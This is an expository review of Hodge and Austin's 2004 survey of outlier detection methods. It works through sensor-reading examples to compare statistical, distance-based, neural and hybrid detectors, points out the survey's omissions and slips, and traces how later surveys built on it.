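# Hodge and Austin's 2004 survey of outlier detection and its bearing on out-of-distribution detection

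## The 2004 survey and its three kinds of outlier detection

Outlier detection means finding observations that do not fit the rest of a data set. Scientists first used it to clean up measurements before analysing them. Banks now use it to detect stolen cards, engineers to detect failing machines, and network administrators to detect intruders. By the early 2000s, researchers in statistics, neural networks and machine learning were all publishing methods for it, often without a shared vocabulary.

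In *A survey of outlier detection methodologies* (2004), Victoria Hodge and Jim Austin compared methods for detecting outliers and tried to tell readers when to use each. The paper appeared in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in October 2004 (volume 22, issue 2, pages 85 to 126). Both worked in the Department of Computer Science at the University of York, in England. Austin had worked on neural networks there since 1986 and, according to the university's *Jim Austin* page, started working with the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 2000. York now lists Hodge as a Senior Researcher in its Centre for Assuring Autonomy, where she works on the safety of robots and other autonomous systems.

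Hodge and Austin wrote that many techniques were "fundamentally identical but with different names chosen by the authors". The names they listed were outlier detection, novelty detection, anomaly detection, noise detection, deviation detection and exception mining. They used "outlier detection" for the whole field, kept "novelty detection" where it seemed appropriate, and sorted the methods by the data each one needs.

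The terminology remained confused after Hodge and Austin's survey. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) adds rogue values, mavericks and dirty data to the list of names. Some later writers have tried to distinguish the terms again. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) defines an anomaly as coming from a different distribution than the normal data, an outlier as an improbable draw from the normal distribution, and a novelty as coming from a new region of a normal distribution that is changing, such as a new breed of horse shown to a horse detector. These differences are real, but researchers do not observe them consistently, so a method's name is a poor guide to what it does. It is still safer to classify a method by the data it needs.

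### What counts as an outlier

Hodge and Austin found no universally accepted definition of an outlier and adopted two. The statistician Frank Grubbs, in a 1969 article, defined it as an observation that "appears to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". Vic Barnett and Toby Lewis, in a textbook, defined it as an observation, or a subset of observations, that "appears to be inconsistent with the remainder of that set of data". The second definition explicitly includes groups, which matters when two faulty readings are side by side.

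Both definitions depend on how an observation looks, and neither supplies a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) criticizes Grubbs's version for leaving "markedly" unquantified. The definitions also don't refer to what produced the observation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, illustrate the consequence with twenty hypothetical measurements, nineteen of them between 7.36 and 7.92 and one of 17.64. If an investigation then showed that a wrong instrument setting had spoiled four of the twenty, only 17.64 would be an outlier by Barnett and Lewis's definition. No method that relies on appearance would find the other three errors, because they look like good data.

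Hodge and Austin also leave out two complications, which keeps their classification simple. The first is a point that belongs to one class but lies inside another, which G. H. John called "surprising veridical data" in 1995. An example is a fraudulent purchase that looks exactly like the cardholder's weekly shopping. For a safety engineer, a fault disguised in this way may be the case that matters most. The second complication is the distinction between outliers and noise. Aggarwal and Yu pointed out in 2001 that an analyst can count every point outside the main clusters as an outlier, or only those that also stand apart from the background noise.

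The right response to a flagged point depends on how the point arose. In the survey's examples, a clerk who mistyped a figure corrects it and returns the record to the normal data, while an analyst deletes a faulty instrument reading. If a population study includes a very tall person, the analyst confirms the height, keeps it, and uses a method that a few extreme values cannot distort. Card fraud or a rotation defect in an aircraft engine calls for an immediate alarm. The operator may then store the abnormal record separately for comparison with later cases, keeping it out of the main data so that it does not affect the model of normal behaviour.

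Grubbs (1974), in *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*, had made much the same distinction for laboratory work. He advised experimenters to keep a value that is just an extreme case of chance variation, but to investigate one that may come from an error, and then perhaps correct or reject it. He also advised them to discard a result if they believe the procedure went badly wrong, even if that result agrees with all the others.

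None of this knowledge comes from the detection method. The astronomy project *SNAD* (2026) distinguishes an "outlier", which is anything the algorithm gives a high score, from an "anomaly", which is an object of scientific interest. An outlier may turn out to be an image artefact or a misclassified catalogue entry.

### Types 1, 2 and 3

**Type 1** detection uses no labels or prior knowledge. It processes the whole data set at once, treats it as static, and flags the most remote points as potential outliers. Hodge and Austin liken it to unsupervised clustering. The method assumes that errors and faults lie apart from the normal data, so it misses any that don't. It is mainly used to analyze data already collected, although a system with a large database that has good coverage can compare new items against it.

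An analyst doing Type 1 detection can treat outliers in two ways. *Diagnosis* means finding and removing them. Many diagnostic methods do this repeatedly, refitting the model to the remaining data each time, until they find no more outliers. *Accommodation* means leaving them in and using a robust method, which draws a boundary around the majority of the data that a few extreme points barely shift. Robust methods take more computing time, so Hodge and Austin recommend non-robust methods when there are few outliers, but say robust ones are necessary when there are many.

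**Type 2** detection is supervised classification. It needs a good spread of examples labelled normal and abnormal, and can then classify new items as they arrive. It assumes that future abnormal cases will resemble the labelled ones, so it may misclassify a new kind of fraud or machine fault unless the classifier generalises very well. Most classifiers also need rebuilding from scratch if the data shift.

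**Type 3** detection, or novelty detection, learns from normal data only (in a very few cases, from abnormal data only). It draws a boundary around normal data and flags whatever falls outside. Hodge and Austin call this semi-supervised because the developer teaches the normal class and the algorithm then recognises abnormality without examples of it. This is useful when abnormal data is hard to obtain, as in their example of an aircraft engine, which nobody wants to sabotage to collect such data. However, the training set must cover the full range of normal behaviour. The boundary can be *hard*, giving a yes-or-no answer, or *soft*, giving a degree of "outlierness" so that an operator can treat a reading just over the line differently from one far beyond it.

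### The three types on one set of readings

To illustrate the differences, suppose a sensor on a machine gives seven vibration readings, in arbitrary units: 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 30 and 30.

A Type 1 method has only the seven numbers. Five sit close together, and the two 30s are remote, 16 units above the nearest of them. The usual z-score, which subtracts the mean from a reading and divides by the standard deviation, can still miss them. Here the mean is 17.1 and the standard deviation is 8.9, so each 30 scores only 1.45, well below the common cut-off of 3. The two 30s inflate the standard deviation, which lowers their own scores. No reading in a sample of seven could reach 3, because, as Iglewicz and Hoaglin explain, a z-score can never exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.27 when n is 7.

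Their alternative replaces the mean with the median (13) and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median (2):

modified score = 0.6745 × (reading − median) / median distance

Each 30 now scores 5.7, well over their suggested cut-off of 3.5. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, also warns that Grubbs's test is for detecting a single outlier and that an analyst who suspects more should use a different test. Diagnosis would now remove both 30s and leave a mean of 12, while accommodation would keep all seven readings and report the median, 13.

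For Type 2, suppose an engineer labels the readings from 10 to 14 normal and both 30s abnormal. The classifier gives each new reading the majority label of its three nearest neighbours. A reading of 29 has 30, 30 and 14 as neighbours, two of which are abnormal, so the classifier correctly labels it abnormal. If the machine then develops a new kind of fault and the reading drops to 0, the nearest neighbours are 10, 11 and 12. All three are labelled normal, so the classifier labels the new reading normal too, even though it is unlike any on record.

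This rule in effect splits the number line at 21.5 and classifies every reading below that as normal, however low. There must also be enough labelled faults to win a vote. With only one 30 on file, even a new reading of 30 would be classified as normal, by two votes to one. Hodge and Austin point out that voting methods have this weakness when outliers are scarce.

Hodge and Austin's general account of Type 2 is less clear on this. In their illustration, everything outside the normal classes counts as an outlier, so a classifier built that way would catch the 0. They also warn that Type 2 cannot always handle outliers from unexpected regions. Both can be true, because the result depends on whether the classifier encloses the normal data or only separates it from the known faults.

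For Type 3, the engineer trains on only the five normal readings and sets the boundary one unit beyond the lowest and highest, from 9 to 15. The method flags both 0 and 29 without having trained on an example of either. With a soft boundary that scores distance beyond the limit, 0 would score 9 and 29 would score 14, while 15.2 would score 0.2 and perhaps prompt only a second look. All three types miss a faulty machine that happens to read 12, which is the disguised fault described earlier.

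### When normal behaviour shifts

Type 3 comes out of the example best, but the example was kind to it. The readings were stable, complete and correctly labelled.

Suppose technicians overhaul the machine and its healthy readings are now 18 to 20. The fixed boundary of 9 to 15 produces an alarm at every reading. Hodge and Austin rightly count adaptability among the strengths of Type 3, since a developer can retrain the model or use one that adjusts as data arrive. But a model that adjusts needs a rule for which new readings to learn from. Say it accepts any reading up to and including the limit, then resets the limit to one unit above the highest reading accepted. A slowly wearing bearing that gives 15, then 16, then 17 will raise the limit each time, and if the wear continues this way, the model will eventually accept a reading of 30 as normal.

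Park, Chiang and Milani (2025) treat this as a separate problem in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*. Concept drift is a change in the underlying distribution of the data. They argue that readings taken during a change mix features of the old and new patterns, while a recurring fault can look like the start of a new normal pattern. Neural networks that predict the next values from past ones can adapt to recurring anomalies without anyone intending it.

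The opposite error happens too. Heavy summer rain in Wabush, Newfoundland, is common for a few weeks but rare over the whole record, so methods that count frequency across the record flag it as anomalous.

Their system keeps a set of normal patterns and switches each one on or off according to how often it has occurred recently. It matched or beat existing methods on real data sets, with the largest gains where short-lived normal patterns recur. Recent frequency is an imperfect test of whether a pattern is normal, because a permanent fault also occurs often. Telling whether a change in the readings comes from wear or an overhaul requires other information, such as a maintenance log.

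### When the training data are incomplete or contain faults

A gap in the normal data causes false alarms. If the engineer recorded the machine only under light load, and a healthy machine under heavy load reads 17, the boundary at 15 is wrong from the first day. Recording more normal data fixes this, at least in principle.

Faults hidden among the "normal" examples are worse, because they make the method miss later faults. If one unnoticed 30 is left in the training set, the same one-unit rule gives a boundary from 9 to 31. The method still flags 0, but it now accepts 29. Hodge and Austin mention this problem only in their conclusion, where they advise developers to consider whether novel records will be mislabelled "normal".

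*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) argues that clean training data are rare in practice, since nobody knows in advance which records are the anomalies. The *Unified Survey* of 2021 distinguishes anomaly detection from novelty detection on this point. In anomaly detection, the training data may contain noise and the algorithm has to find the normal samples itself, whereas in novelty detection someone can supply a clean set.

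Recent experiments show that even a little contamination in the training data can harm a Type 3 method. *ContraLog* (2026) describes a detector for computer log files that is Type 3 because it trains only on normal sequences, and tests it with abnormal sequences mislabelled as normal in the training data. Contamination of up to 2% did moderate harm. Performance declined more steeply from 3%, and at 5% the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults caught, fell to 62.12%.

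Type 2 methods can also suffer from hidden anomalies in the training data. *IMPACT* (2026) reports tests on time series in which the competing methods had some labelled anomalies and treated all the unlabelled data as normal. These methods got steadily worse as contamination rose from 2% to 10%. The paper attributes this to test anomalies passing as normal because they resemble the hidden ones, as in the vibration example. *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) reports that, for data in tables, unlabelled anomalies in the training set hurt most methods, especially those that estimate density (how concentrated the data are around a point).

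*IMPACT* and *TACTIC* each present a remedy that does best in that paper's own tests, so the size of those advantages calls for some caution. The damage is harder to doubt, particularly because the *ContraLog* figures count against the method that paper proposes.

The survey describes one remedy under Type 1. If the training set may contain faults, the developer can treat it as unlabelled data and draw a robust boundary around the majority. For the contaminated set 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 30, the modified score with its cut-off of 3.5 gives limits of about 4.7 and 20.3, which exclude the stray 30 and flag both 29 and 0. However, this boundary is looser than the one from clean data, so a reading of 18 from a faulty machine would now pass.

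## The statistical, neural, machine-learning and hybrid methods it compared

Hodge and Austin also classified the methods by the field they came from, because the type of a detection problem determines what data a developer should collect but leaves many algorithms to choose from. The statistical methods fall into four groups. Proximity-based methods measure distances between records, parametric methods assume a distribution of known form, non-parametric methods assume none, and semi-parametric methods combine many small local models into one. The neural networks are either supervised or unsupervised. The machine-learning methods include decision trees, rule-based systems and clustering algorithms for large databases, and hybrids combine methods from at least two fields.

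### Grubbs' test and masking

Grubbs' test takes the reading furthest from the mean and compares the size of its z-score, Z, with a critical value. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, NIST gives this as

critical Z = (N − 1)/√N × √(t² / (N − 2 + t²))

where N is the number of readings and t is the value that Student's t distribution, with N − 2 degrees of freedom, exceeds with probability 0.05/(2N). Dividing by N allows for the fact that the analyst picked the most extreme of N readings.

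With only one fault, the vibration readings are 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 30. The mean is 15, the standard deviation is 7.48 and Z is 2.00. That is above 1.89, the critical value for six readings in the table in GraphPad's *Detecting outliers with Grubbs' test*, so the test flags the 30. With both 30s in the data, Z is 1.45, as before, which is below the critical value of 2.02 for seven readings, so the test flags neither.

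Statisticians call this masking. Repeating the test doesn't help, as NIST's *GRUBBS TEST* explains, because the first round finds nothing and the analyst stops. The generalised extreme Studentized deviate test avoids this problem. The analyst sets an upper limit on the number of outliers, then removes the most extreme reading and recalculates until reaching that limit, whatever the result at each step. The last step at which Z exceeds its critical value gives the number of outliers. With a limit of two, Z is 1.45 at the first step, below the critical value of 2.02, and 2.00 at the second, above the critical value of 1.89. Both 30s therefore count as outliers, though seven readings are too few to rely on this test.

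Hodge and Austin note that Grubbs' test needs no user parameters, but warn that it depends on the number of records. They don't mention masking or the assumption that the data are roughly normal. A reader who knew the test only from their survey could run it on the seven readings and conclude that the machine was healthy.

### Distances and the choice of neighbourhood

Proximity-based methods make no assumption about how the data are distributed. One of the simplest measures the distance from each point to its m-th nearest neighbour and flags the point as an outlier if that distance exceeds a threshold.

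The result depends on m. With m = 1, each 30 is the other's nearest neighbour, at a distance of 0, so the two faults look like the most ordinary readings in the set. With m = 2, each 30 gets a distance of 16, because its second neighbour is the 14, while no normal reading gets a distance above 2. Values of 3 and 4 also work, but the method fails again at m = 5. Each normal reading has only four normal neighbours, so its fifth is a 30, and the normal reading of 10 gets a distance of 20, compared with 19 for the faults.

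In this example, m must be at least as large as the clump of faults and smaller than the group of normal readings. An analyst seldom knows either size in advance. The data may not be enough to tell whether the clump is made of faults, since two readings of 30 could also come from a rare but healthy way of running the machine. In *LOF* (2000), Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues discuss a group of 35 points that could be a small cluster or a set of outliers, and say the answer depends on the application.

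Hodge and Austin describe several versions of this method. In their account, Knorr and Ng (1998) call a point normal if at least m of its k nearest neighbours lie within a distance d, while Byers and Raftery (1998) require the m-th nearest to lie within d. These rules are the same, because at least m of the k nearest neighbours lie within d exactly when the m-th nearest does, though Hodge and Austin call them "very similar" and note that the second has one parameter fewer. Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000), drop the threshold and label the n points farthest from their m-th nearest neighbour as outliers. This always produces n outliers, even from clean data. Given only the readings from 10 to 14, with m and n both set to 2, it would pick out 10 and 14.

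Hodge and Austin credit these methods with being simple to implement and assuming no particular distribution. But the methods are slow, because comparing every record with every other takes time proportional to n²m, where n is the number of records and m the number of attributes.

The clustering method k-means needs less computation to check a new record. It summarises the data as k clusters, each with a centre and a radius that reaches its furthest member, and flags a new record that falls outside all of them. The developer has to run it several times to find a good k. One faulty record in the training data can also make a cluster far too wide. If a single cluster is fitted to 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 30, its centre is 15 and its radius is 15, so the method accepts anything from 0 to 30.

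### Several sensors at once

When readings from different sensors are correlated, Euclidean distance from the mean can fail to separate faults from normal operation. Suppose a machine's vibration rises with its speed, with a correlation of 0.9, and an engineer rescales both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If both readings are 2, the machine is running fast and vibrating about as much as expected. A machine with vibration at 2 and speed at −2 is vibrating heavily while running slowly, which looks like a fault. Both points are the same distance from the mean, 2.83.

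Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the record, μ is the mean of the data and C is the covariance matrix, which records how the attributes vary together. The healthy machine now scores 2.05 and the faulty one 8.94. Hodge and Austin warn that the calculation takes a lot of computation for large data sets with many attributes, since finding the correlations requires a pass through all the data. With one attribute, the formula reduces to Grubbs' Z. Like Z, it is subject to masking when the analyst estimates μ and C from data that contain outliers. The minimum volume ellipsoid, a parametric method, resists masking by fitting the smallest ellipsoid that covers about half the data, but it leaves many normal points outside if there are few outliers.

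It also works only with few attributes, because of the curse of dimensionality. If each attribute's range is divided into ten bins and 1,000 records are spread evenly across them, one attribute gives 100 records per bin, three give one record per cell, and ten give one record for every ten million cells. Density becomes very hard to estimate, and the outline of the normal data is hard to make out. Distances also become less informative because points in many dimensions tend to be about equally far apart, an effect for which Togaware's data-mining guide cites Beyer and colleagues (1999).

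One remedy for the curse of dimensionality is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. Hodge and Austin report that Faloutsos and colleagues (1997) recommend keeping enough directions to account for at least 85% of the variance. They call the technique an "ideal pre-processor" for methods that suffer from the curse.

This advice is risky. In the two-sensor example, the direction in which speed and vibration rise together accounts for 95% of the variance, so the engineer would keep only that one. The faulty machine's position along it is 0, which is exactly average, so the pre-processing removes the evidence of the fault before any detector runs.

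The same analysis works well as a detector. Faloutsos and colleagues used the retained directions to predict one attribute of a record from the others, and flagged the record if the prediction was wrong. For the faulty machine, the predicted vibration at a speed of −2 is −2, but the sensor reads 2.

### Networks that reconstruct their input

The auto-associative network, now usually called an autoencoder, extends this idea to curved relationships. Its developer trains it in three steps:

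1. Feed each normal record x into a network whose middle layer has fewer units than there are attributes, so that the network has to compress the record.
2. Have the output layer produce a reconstruction x̂ with as many values as x.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², over all the normal records.

The network should reproduce a new record almost unchanged if it follows the normal pattern, and poorly if it doesn't. Japkowicz and colleagues (1995) counted how many outputs differed from their inputs and flagged the record if the count passed a threshold. Hodge and Austin cite a comparison by Taylor and Addison (2000) in which these networks detected novelties more accurately than two rival methods. However, training is slow, and the developer has to find several settings by trial and error.

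The threshold is also a problem. Hodge and Austin say Japkowicz set it to minimise both false positives and false negatives. But counting false negatives takes some abnormal examples, so even a network trained only on normal data, as Type 3 requires, needs a few of them to tune its threshold this way.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture estimates the density of the normal data by adding up several bell curves:

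p(x) = Σ αⱼ φⱼ(x)

Each φⱼ is a bell curve with its own centre and width, and the weights αⱼ sum to 1. A new reading is an outlier if p(x) falls below a threshold.

Suppose the machine reads around 12 under light load and around 20 under heavy load, equally often, and never in between. A single bell curve fitted to all the data would peak at 16, so a reading of 16 would count as the most normal possible. In a mixture of two curves centred on 12 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density at 16 is about 1,500 times lower than at 12.

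According to Hodge and Austin, semi-parametric methods aim to combine the speed of parametric methods with the flexibility of non-parametric ones. To detect abnormal brain signals, such as those of epilepsy, Roberts and Tarassenko (1995) added a new curve to their model whenever a training example lay too far from the existing curves. The usual fitting procedure, expectation maximisation, can converge to a poor solution.

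### Trees, rules and combined systems

None of these distances or densities makes sense for an attribute such as the manufacturer of a bearing, whose values have no order. Decision trees can handle such data. They split the records by one attribute at a time until each branch contains mostly one class.

John (1995) used decision-tree pruning to find errors in databases. Pruning cuts off branches that add little. John treated the records behind those branches as outliers, removed them, trained a new tree and repeated the process until there was nothing left to prune. Suppose 20 maintenance records describe bearings from the same manufacturer on the night shift. Nineteen are labelled "passed" and one "failed", and the tree has grown an extra branch just to fit the failed one. Pruning that branch identifies the record as an outlier because its label disagrees with those of similar records, but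 the label could be either a typing error or the only real failure in the set.

Hodge and Austin say that decision trees cope well with noise, large data sets and many attributes, but draw simple boundaries and can overfit. They recommend trees for Type 2 and advise against them for Type 3, because a tree does not enclose the normal data. Rule-based systems are similar, and a developer can add a rule without rebuilding the rest. The database clustering algorithms BIRCH and DBSCAN are fast and can identify outliers, but do not measure how outlying each point is.

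Hybrids use one method to make up for another's weakness. Nairac and colleagues (1999) monitored jet-engine vibration using k-means to check the overall shape of each vibration signature and a neural network to predict the next value from the previous ones. Other hybrids combine classifiers by voting. Brodley and Friedl (1996) discarded a training example only if three different classifiers all rejected it. Suppose each classifier catches 80% of the bad examples and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, and their errors are independent. A unanimous vote would discard 0.1% of the good examples but catch 51% of the bad ones. A majority vote would catch 90% of the bad examples and discard 2.8% of the good ones. Real classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so either kind of vote would usually help less than this.

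### Are the fields really different?

Hodge and Austin themselves point out many likenesses between methods from different fields. They liken the auto-associative network to principal component analysis. They also say that a self-organising map, an unsupervised network whose nodes move towards the data during training, equates to k-means with one cluster per node. A radial basis function network, whose hidden units respond to inputs near their centres, is in their account similar to a Gaussian mixture. Grouping the methods by what they measure puts these pairs together:

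| What the method measures | Method | Field in the survey | Type in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest centre | k-means | Statistics | 3 |
| Distance to the nearest centre | Self-organising map | Neural networks | 3 |
| Error in prediction or reconstruction | Principal component analysis | Statistics | 1 or 3 |
| Error in prediction or reconstruction | Auto-associative network | Neural networks | 3 |
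| Closeness to a set of bell curves | Gaussian mixture | Statistics | 3 |
| Closeness to a set of bell curves | Radial basis function network | Neural networks | 3 |

Unlike k-means, the self-organising map moves the neighbours of the winning node as well as the node itself. The versions in the survey also mostly use one distance threshold for the whole map, whereas k-means gives each cluster its own radius. The difference in thresholds matters if some normal conditions vary more than others, and knowing about it is more useful to a developer choosing between the two methods than knowing that one is a neural network.

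Support vector machines blur the line further. These classify a new record z by comparing it with stored examples xⱼ:

class = sign(Σ αⱼ Lⱼ K(xⱼ, z) + b)

Lⱼ is the label of example j, either +1 or −1. The kernel K measures similarity, and training sets the weights αⱼ and the constant b. Hodge and Austin put the method under semi-parametric statistics, but note that a Gaussian kernel makes it equivalent to a radial basis function network. They also say that a sigmoid kernel makes it equivalent to a neural network with no hidden layers, but that network should have one hidden layer, with a unit for each stored example.

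The labels "supervised" and "unsupervised" can also be confusing because they change meaning between the two classifications. Type 1 detection is unsupervised, but most of the unsupervised networks in the survey do Type 3 detection, learning from normal data. The auto-associative network also does Type 3 detection, but the survey lists it under supervised networks because its input serves as the correct answer during training.

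The kind of data a method accepts is a more useful distinction than the field it came from. Statistical and neural methods generally need numbers, while trees and rules accept categories. BIRCH is an exception, since it is classed under machine learning but takes only numerical data. The classification by field is a weak guide for choosing a method, though in 2004 it could help statisticians and neural-network researchers learn about each other's work. Hodge and Austin mention an alternative in one sentence, describing their algorithms as distance-based, set-based, density-based, depth-based, model-based and graph-based, but they didn't organise the survey that way.

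### Two important omissions

Hodge and Austin do not cite the local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues presented at the 2000 SIGMOD database conference, although they cite the paper by Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim from the same conference. They also warn that a neighbourhood setting has to suit data with sharp changes in density, which is the problem the local outlier factor addresses.

Suppose the machine also idles, with healthy readings of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and a fault while idling gives a reading of 2.0. Under load it still reads 10 to 14. The fault is 0.7 from its second-nearest neighbour, while every healthy reading under load is at least 1 from its second-nearest neighbour. Any single distance threshold that catches the fault therefore also flags all the healthy readings under load.

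Breunig and colleagues compare each point's density with that of its neighbours:

local outlier factor = average density of the neighbours / density of the point

They define density as 1 divided by the average distance to the neighbours, after raising very short distances to reduce chance variation. A factor near 1 means a point is about as crowded as its surroundings. With two neighbours, the idling fault scores 4.3 and no healthy reading scores above 1.25.

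"LOF: Identifying Density-Based Local Outliers" included a test on 375 players in the German football league. The third-strongest outlier was Hans-Jörg Butt, a goalkeeper who had scored seven goals, which would be unremarkable for a forward. The paper recommends using at least 10 neighbours, trying a range of sizes and taking each point's highest score. It acknowledges that the density becomes infinite where the same value is repeated often enough, as can happen when a sensor sticks on a wrong reading. The analyst then has to count only distinct values.

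The survey also omits the one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) presented in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*. The user chooses a fraction between 0 and 1, and the method looks for a simple region that should exclude only that fraction of new normal data. This is Type 3 detection with an explicit setting for false alarms. The omission is odd because the survey uses aircraft engines to explain why Type 3 is needed, and Hayton, Schölkopf and colleagues (2000) had already applied support vectors to jet engines in *Support Vector Novelty Detection Applied to Jet Engine Vibration Spectra*.

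### Technical slips

Some of the survey's errors could lead a reader to the wrong method. The most serious concerns a close relative of the one-class machine. Hodge and Austin cite Tax, Ypma and Duin's *Support vector data description applied to machine vibration analysis* (1999) as Type 2 classification. But Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, explain that the method needs examples of only one class. It finds the smallest sphere, with centre a and radius R, around all or most of them:

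minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to |xᵢ − a|² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Each ξᵢ lets a training example lie outside the sphere, with a penalty set by C. If the sphere encloses all the readings from 10 to 14, its centre is 12 and its radius is 2. Tax and Duin estimate the false-alarm rate as the share of training examples that fix the boundary. Here that is two out of five, or 40%, so five readings are too few to establish much.

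A later version of the method, described in Tax and Duin's *Support Vector Data Description* (2004), could also use abnormal examples to tighten the boundary, but didn't require them. The method is ideal for a reader with only normal data, who might skip it because of the Type 2 label. Hodge and Austin do call it "novelty detection" in the next paragraph, which may keep an attentive reader from making this mistake.

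For Gaussian mixtures, Hodge and Austin give a formula for p(t|x), the probability of a target t given an input x, but detecting unusual inputs requires p(x). Code that followed their formula would measure how surprising an output was for its input, and could miss an input unlike anything in the training data.

They also describe least median of squares, a way of fitting a line, as "non-robust", and then say that it tolerates more outliers than ordinary least squares. The second statement is right, as fitting a single constant to the seven vibration readings shows. Least squares gives the mean, 17.1, which the two 30s pull upwards. Least median of squares minimises the middle squared error and gives 11.5 or 12.5 (the two tie), so the 30s have no effect. They say in their introduction that Torr and Murray (1993) used plain least squares when outliers were few, so they may have mixed up the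 two names. The "non-robust" label could lead someone with many outliers to reject a suitable method.

The survey's least harmful error is its claim that computing time grows "exponentially" for proximity-based methods, since the same paragraph gives the correct figure, n²m for n records with m attributes. Doubling the number of records quadruples the work, whereas exponential growth would multiply it by a fixed factor with every few records added. Breunig and colleagues used a suitable index and measured nearly linear growth on data with two and five attributes, although the advantage faded at ten and twenty. Anyone who took "exponential" literally would rule out nearest neighbours for 1,000 records with ten attributes, which would take about ten million simple comparisons.

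## Citations, later surveys and tests of its advice

Hodge and Austin's survey has been widely cited despite its omissions and errors. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* examined 56 general surveys of the field and ranked it second by citations, using Google Scholar counts from January 2023. Hodge and Austin's survey had averaged 227 citations a year over 19 years, or about 4,300 in total. The leader, *Anomaly detection*, by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), had averaged 869 a year over 14 years, or about 12,200 in total.

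*Anomaly detection* has 10,531 citations in Scopus, according to an undated University at Buffalo page. That count is not comparable with Google Scholar counts because the two indexes do not cover the same publications.

### What other authors cite it for

Some authors take very little from the survey. In *A Taxonomy Framework for Unsupervised Outlier Detection Techniques for Multi-Type Data Sets*, Zhang, Meratnia and Havinga cite it for its list of alternative names for outlier detection and its statement that no single method works everywhere. Hodge and Austin cite it in their own later work as a general reference on the subject.

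Works on avian influenza outbreaks, deceptive Yelp ratings, loads on wind-turbine towers and container traffic at Qingdao port cite Hodge and Austin's survey, according to the mathematics portal MaRDI. Their titles don't show what each work used the survey for. Of the 1,859 people who had saved the survey in the reference manager Mendeley, 40% were in computer science, 17% in engineering and only 3% in mathematics, although much of it is about statistics. The discipline of another 21% was unknown.

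Hodge and Austin's classification had some influence on later surveys. The meta-survey grouped 25 of the better surveys by vocabulary and placed Hodge and Austin's with four others, published between 2006 and 2021. All five classify methods in much the same way, and the meta-survey credits the 2004 paper with inspiring the later ones. Thirteen of the 56 surveys contained plagiarism, and some of the copied text and images came from Hodge and Austin.

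### What later surveys kept and replaced

Chandola and colleagues cited 361 works, compared with 66 in the 2004 survey. They kept the division by labels, as supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised, but largely dropped the division by academic field. As the abstract of *Anomaly detection* explains, they grouped methods by approach and stated the assumption each group makes about how normal and anomalous data differ. Nearest-neighbour methods assume that normal points have close neighbours and anomalies do not. An analyst can check this assumption against the data; the two vibration readings of 30, for example, violate it when m = 1.

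They also classified the anomalies themselves. A *point anomaly* is a single record that is odd on its own, such as a reading of 30. A *contextual anomaly* is odd only in its circumstances, such as a reading of 12, which is normal under load, from a machine that should be idling. A *collective anomaly* is a group of records that are odd together. For example, a sensor that reports exactly 12.00 for an hour has probably stuck, although each reading is normal on its own.

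Chandola's categories help with the disguised faults that all three of Hodge and Austin's types missed. Some of these faults become detectable if the developer also records whether the machine is idling, or gives the method an hour of readings at a time. Hodge and Austin's types describe what labels a developer has, while Chandola's categories help the developer decide what to put in each record.

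Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Twente, object that Hodge and Austin deal only with simple data, usually with a few numerical attributes. Their taxonomy covers unsupervised methods and sorts them by the data they can handle. Besides simple data, it has branches for data with many attributes, mixtures of numbers and categories, sequences such as DNA, spatial data, streams, and data that vary over space and time. Two decision trees help the reader choose a technique, one starting from the application and the other from the type of data.

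The objection is a little harsh. Hodge and Austin cite papers on high-dimensional data, time series and spatial outliers, and they recommend decision trees for categorical data. But they organize their headings by method, so a reader with DNA sequences would not know which section to read. Hodge's later paper, *Outlier Detection in Big Data* (2014), discusses large, changing collections of data that traditional methods appear to have trouble processing.

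The Twente taxonomy also distinguishes global outliers, which stand out from the whole data set, from local ones, which stand out from their neighbours. The meta-survey describes a paradox in this distinction. A point's neighbours are the points closest to it, so a point far from them must be at least as far from everything else. The local outlier factor avoids this problem by choosing neighbours by distance but comparing them by density, which is how it detected the idling fault.

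Two other surveys group methods by what they compute: *A review of novelty detection* (2014), by Pimentel, Clifton and colleagues, and *A unifying review of deep and shallow anomaly detection* (2021), by Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues. According to the meta-survey, both have groups for methods that estimate the density of normal data, methods that draw a boundary around it, and methods that reconstruct a record and measure the error. Principal component analysis and the auto-associative network belong in the last group.

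Ruff and colleagues fit modern deep networks into the same scheme as the older methods. They also define an anomaly mathematically, as a point x where the density of normal data is no higher than a threshold:

p(x) ≤ τ

This makes Grubbs's "deviate markedly" precise, though someone still has to choose τ. They extend Chandola's three kinds of anomaly with two that matter for images: low-level ones, such as an odd texture, and high-level ones, such as an object that should not be there.

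### Criticism of the classification by field

The meta-survey doubts that "statistical methods" is a meaningful category at all, since many methods based on distance are density estimates in disguise. The vibration readings show why. With one attribute, a simple estimate of the density around a reading is

density ≈ m / (2nr)

where n is the number of readings and r is the distance to the m-th nearest neighbour. For the original seven readings and m = 2, the density is 0.14 at 12 and 0.009 at 30. Since m and n are the same for every reading, flagging those with a large r is exactly the same as flagging those with a low density.

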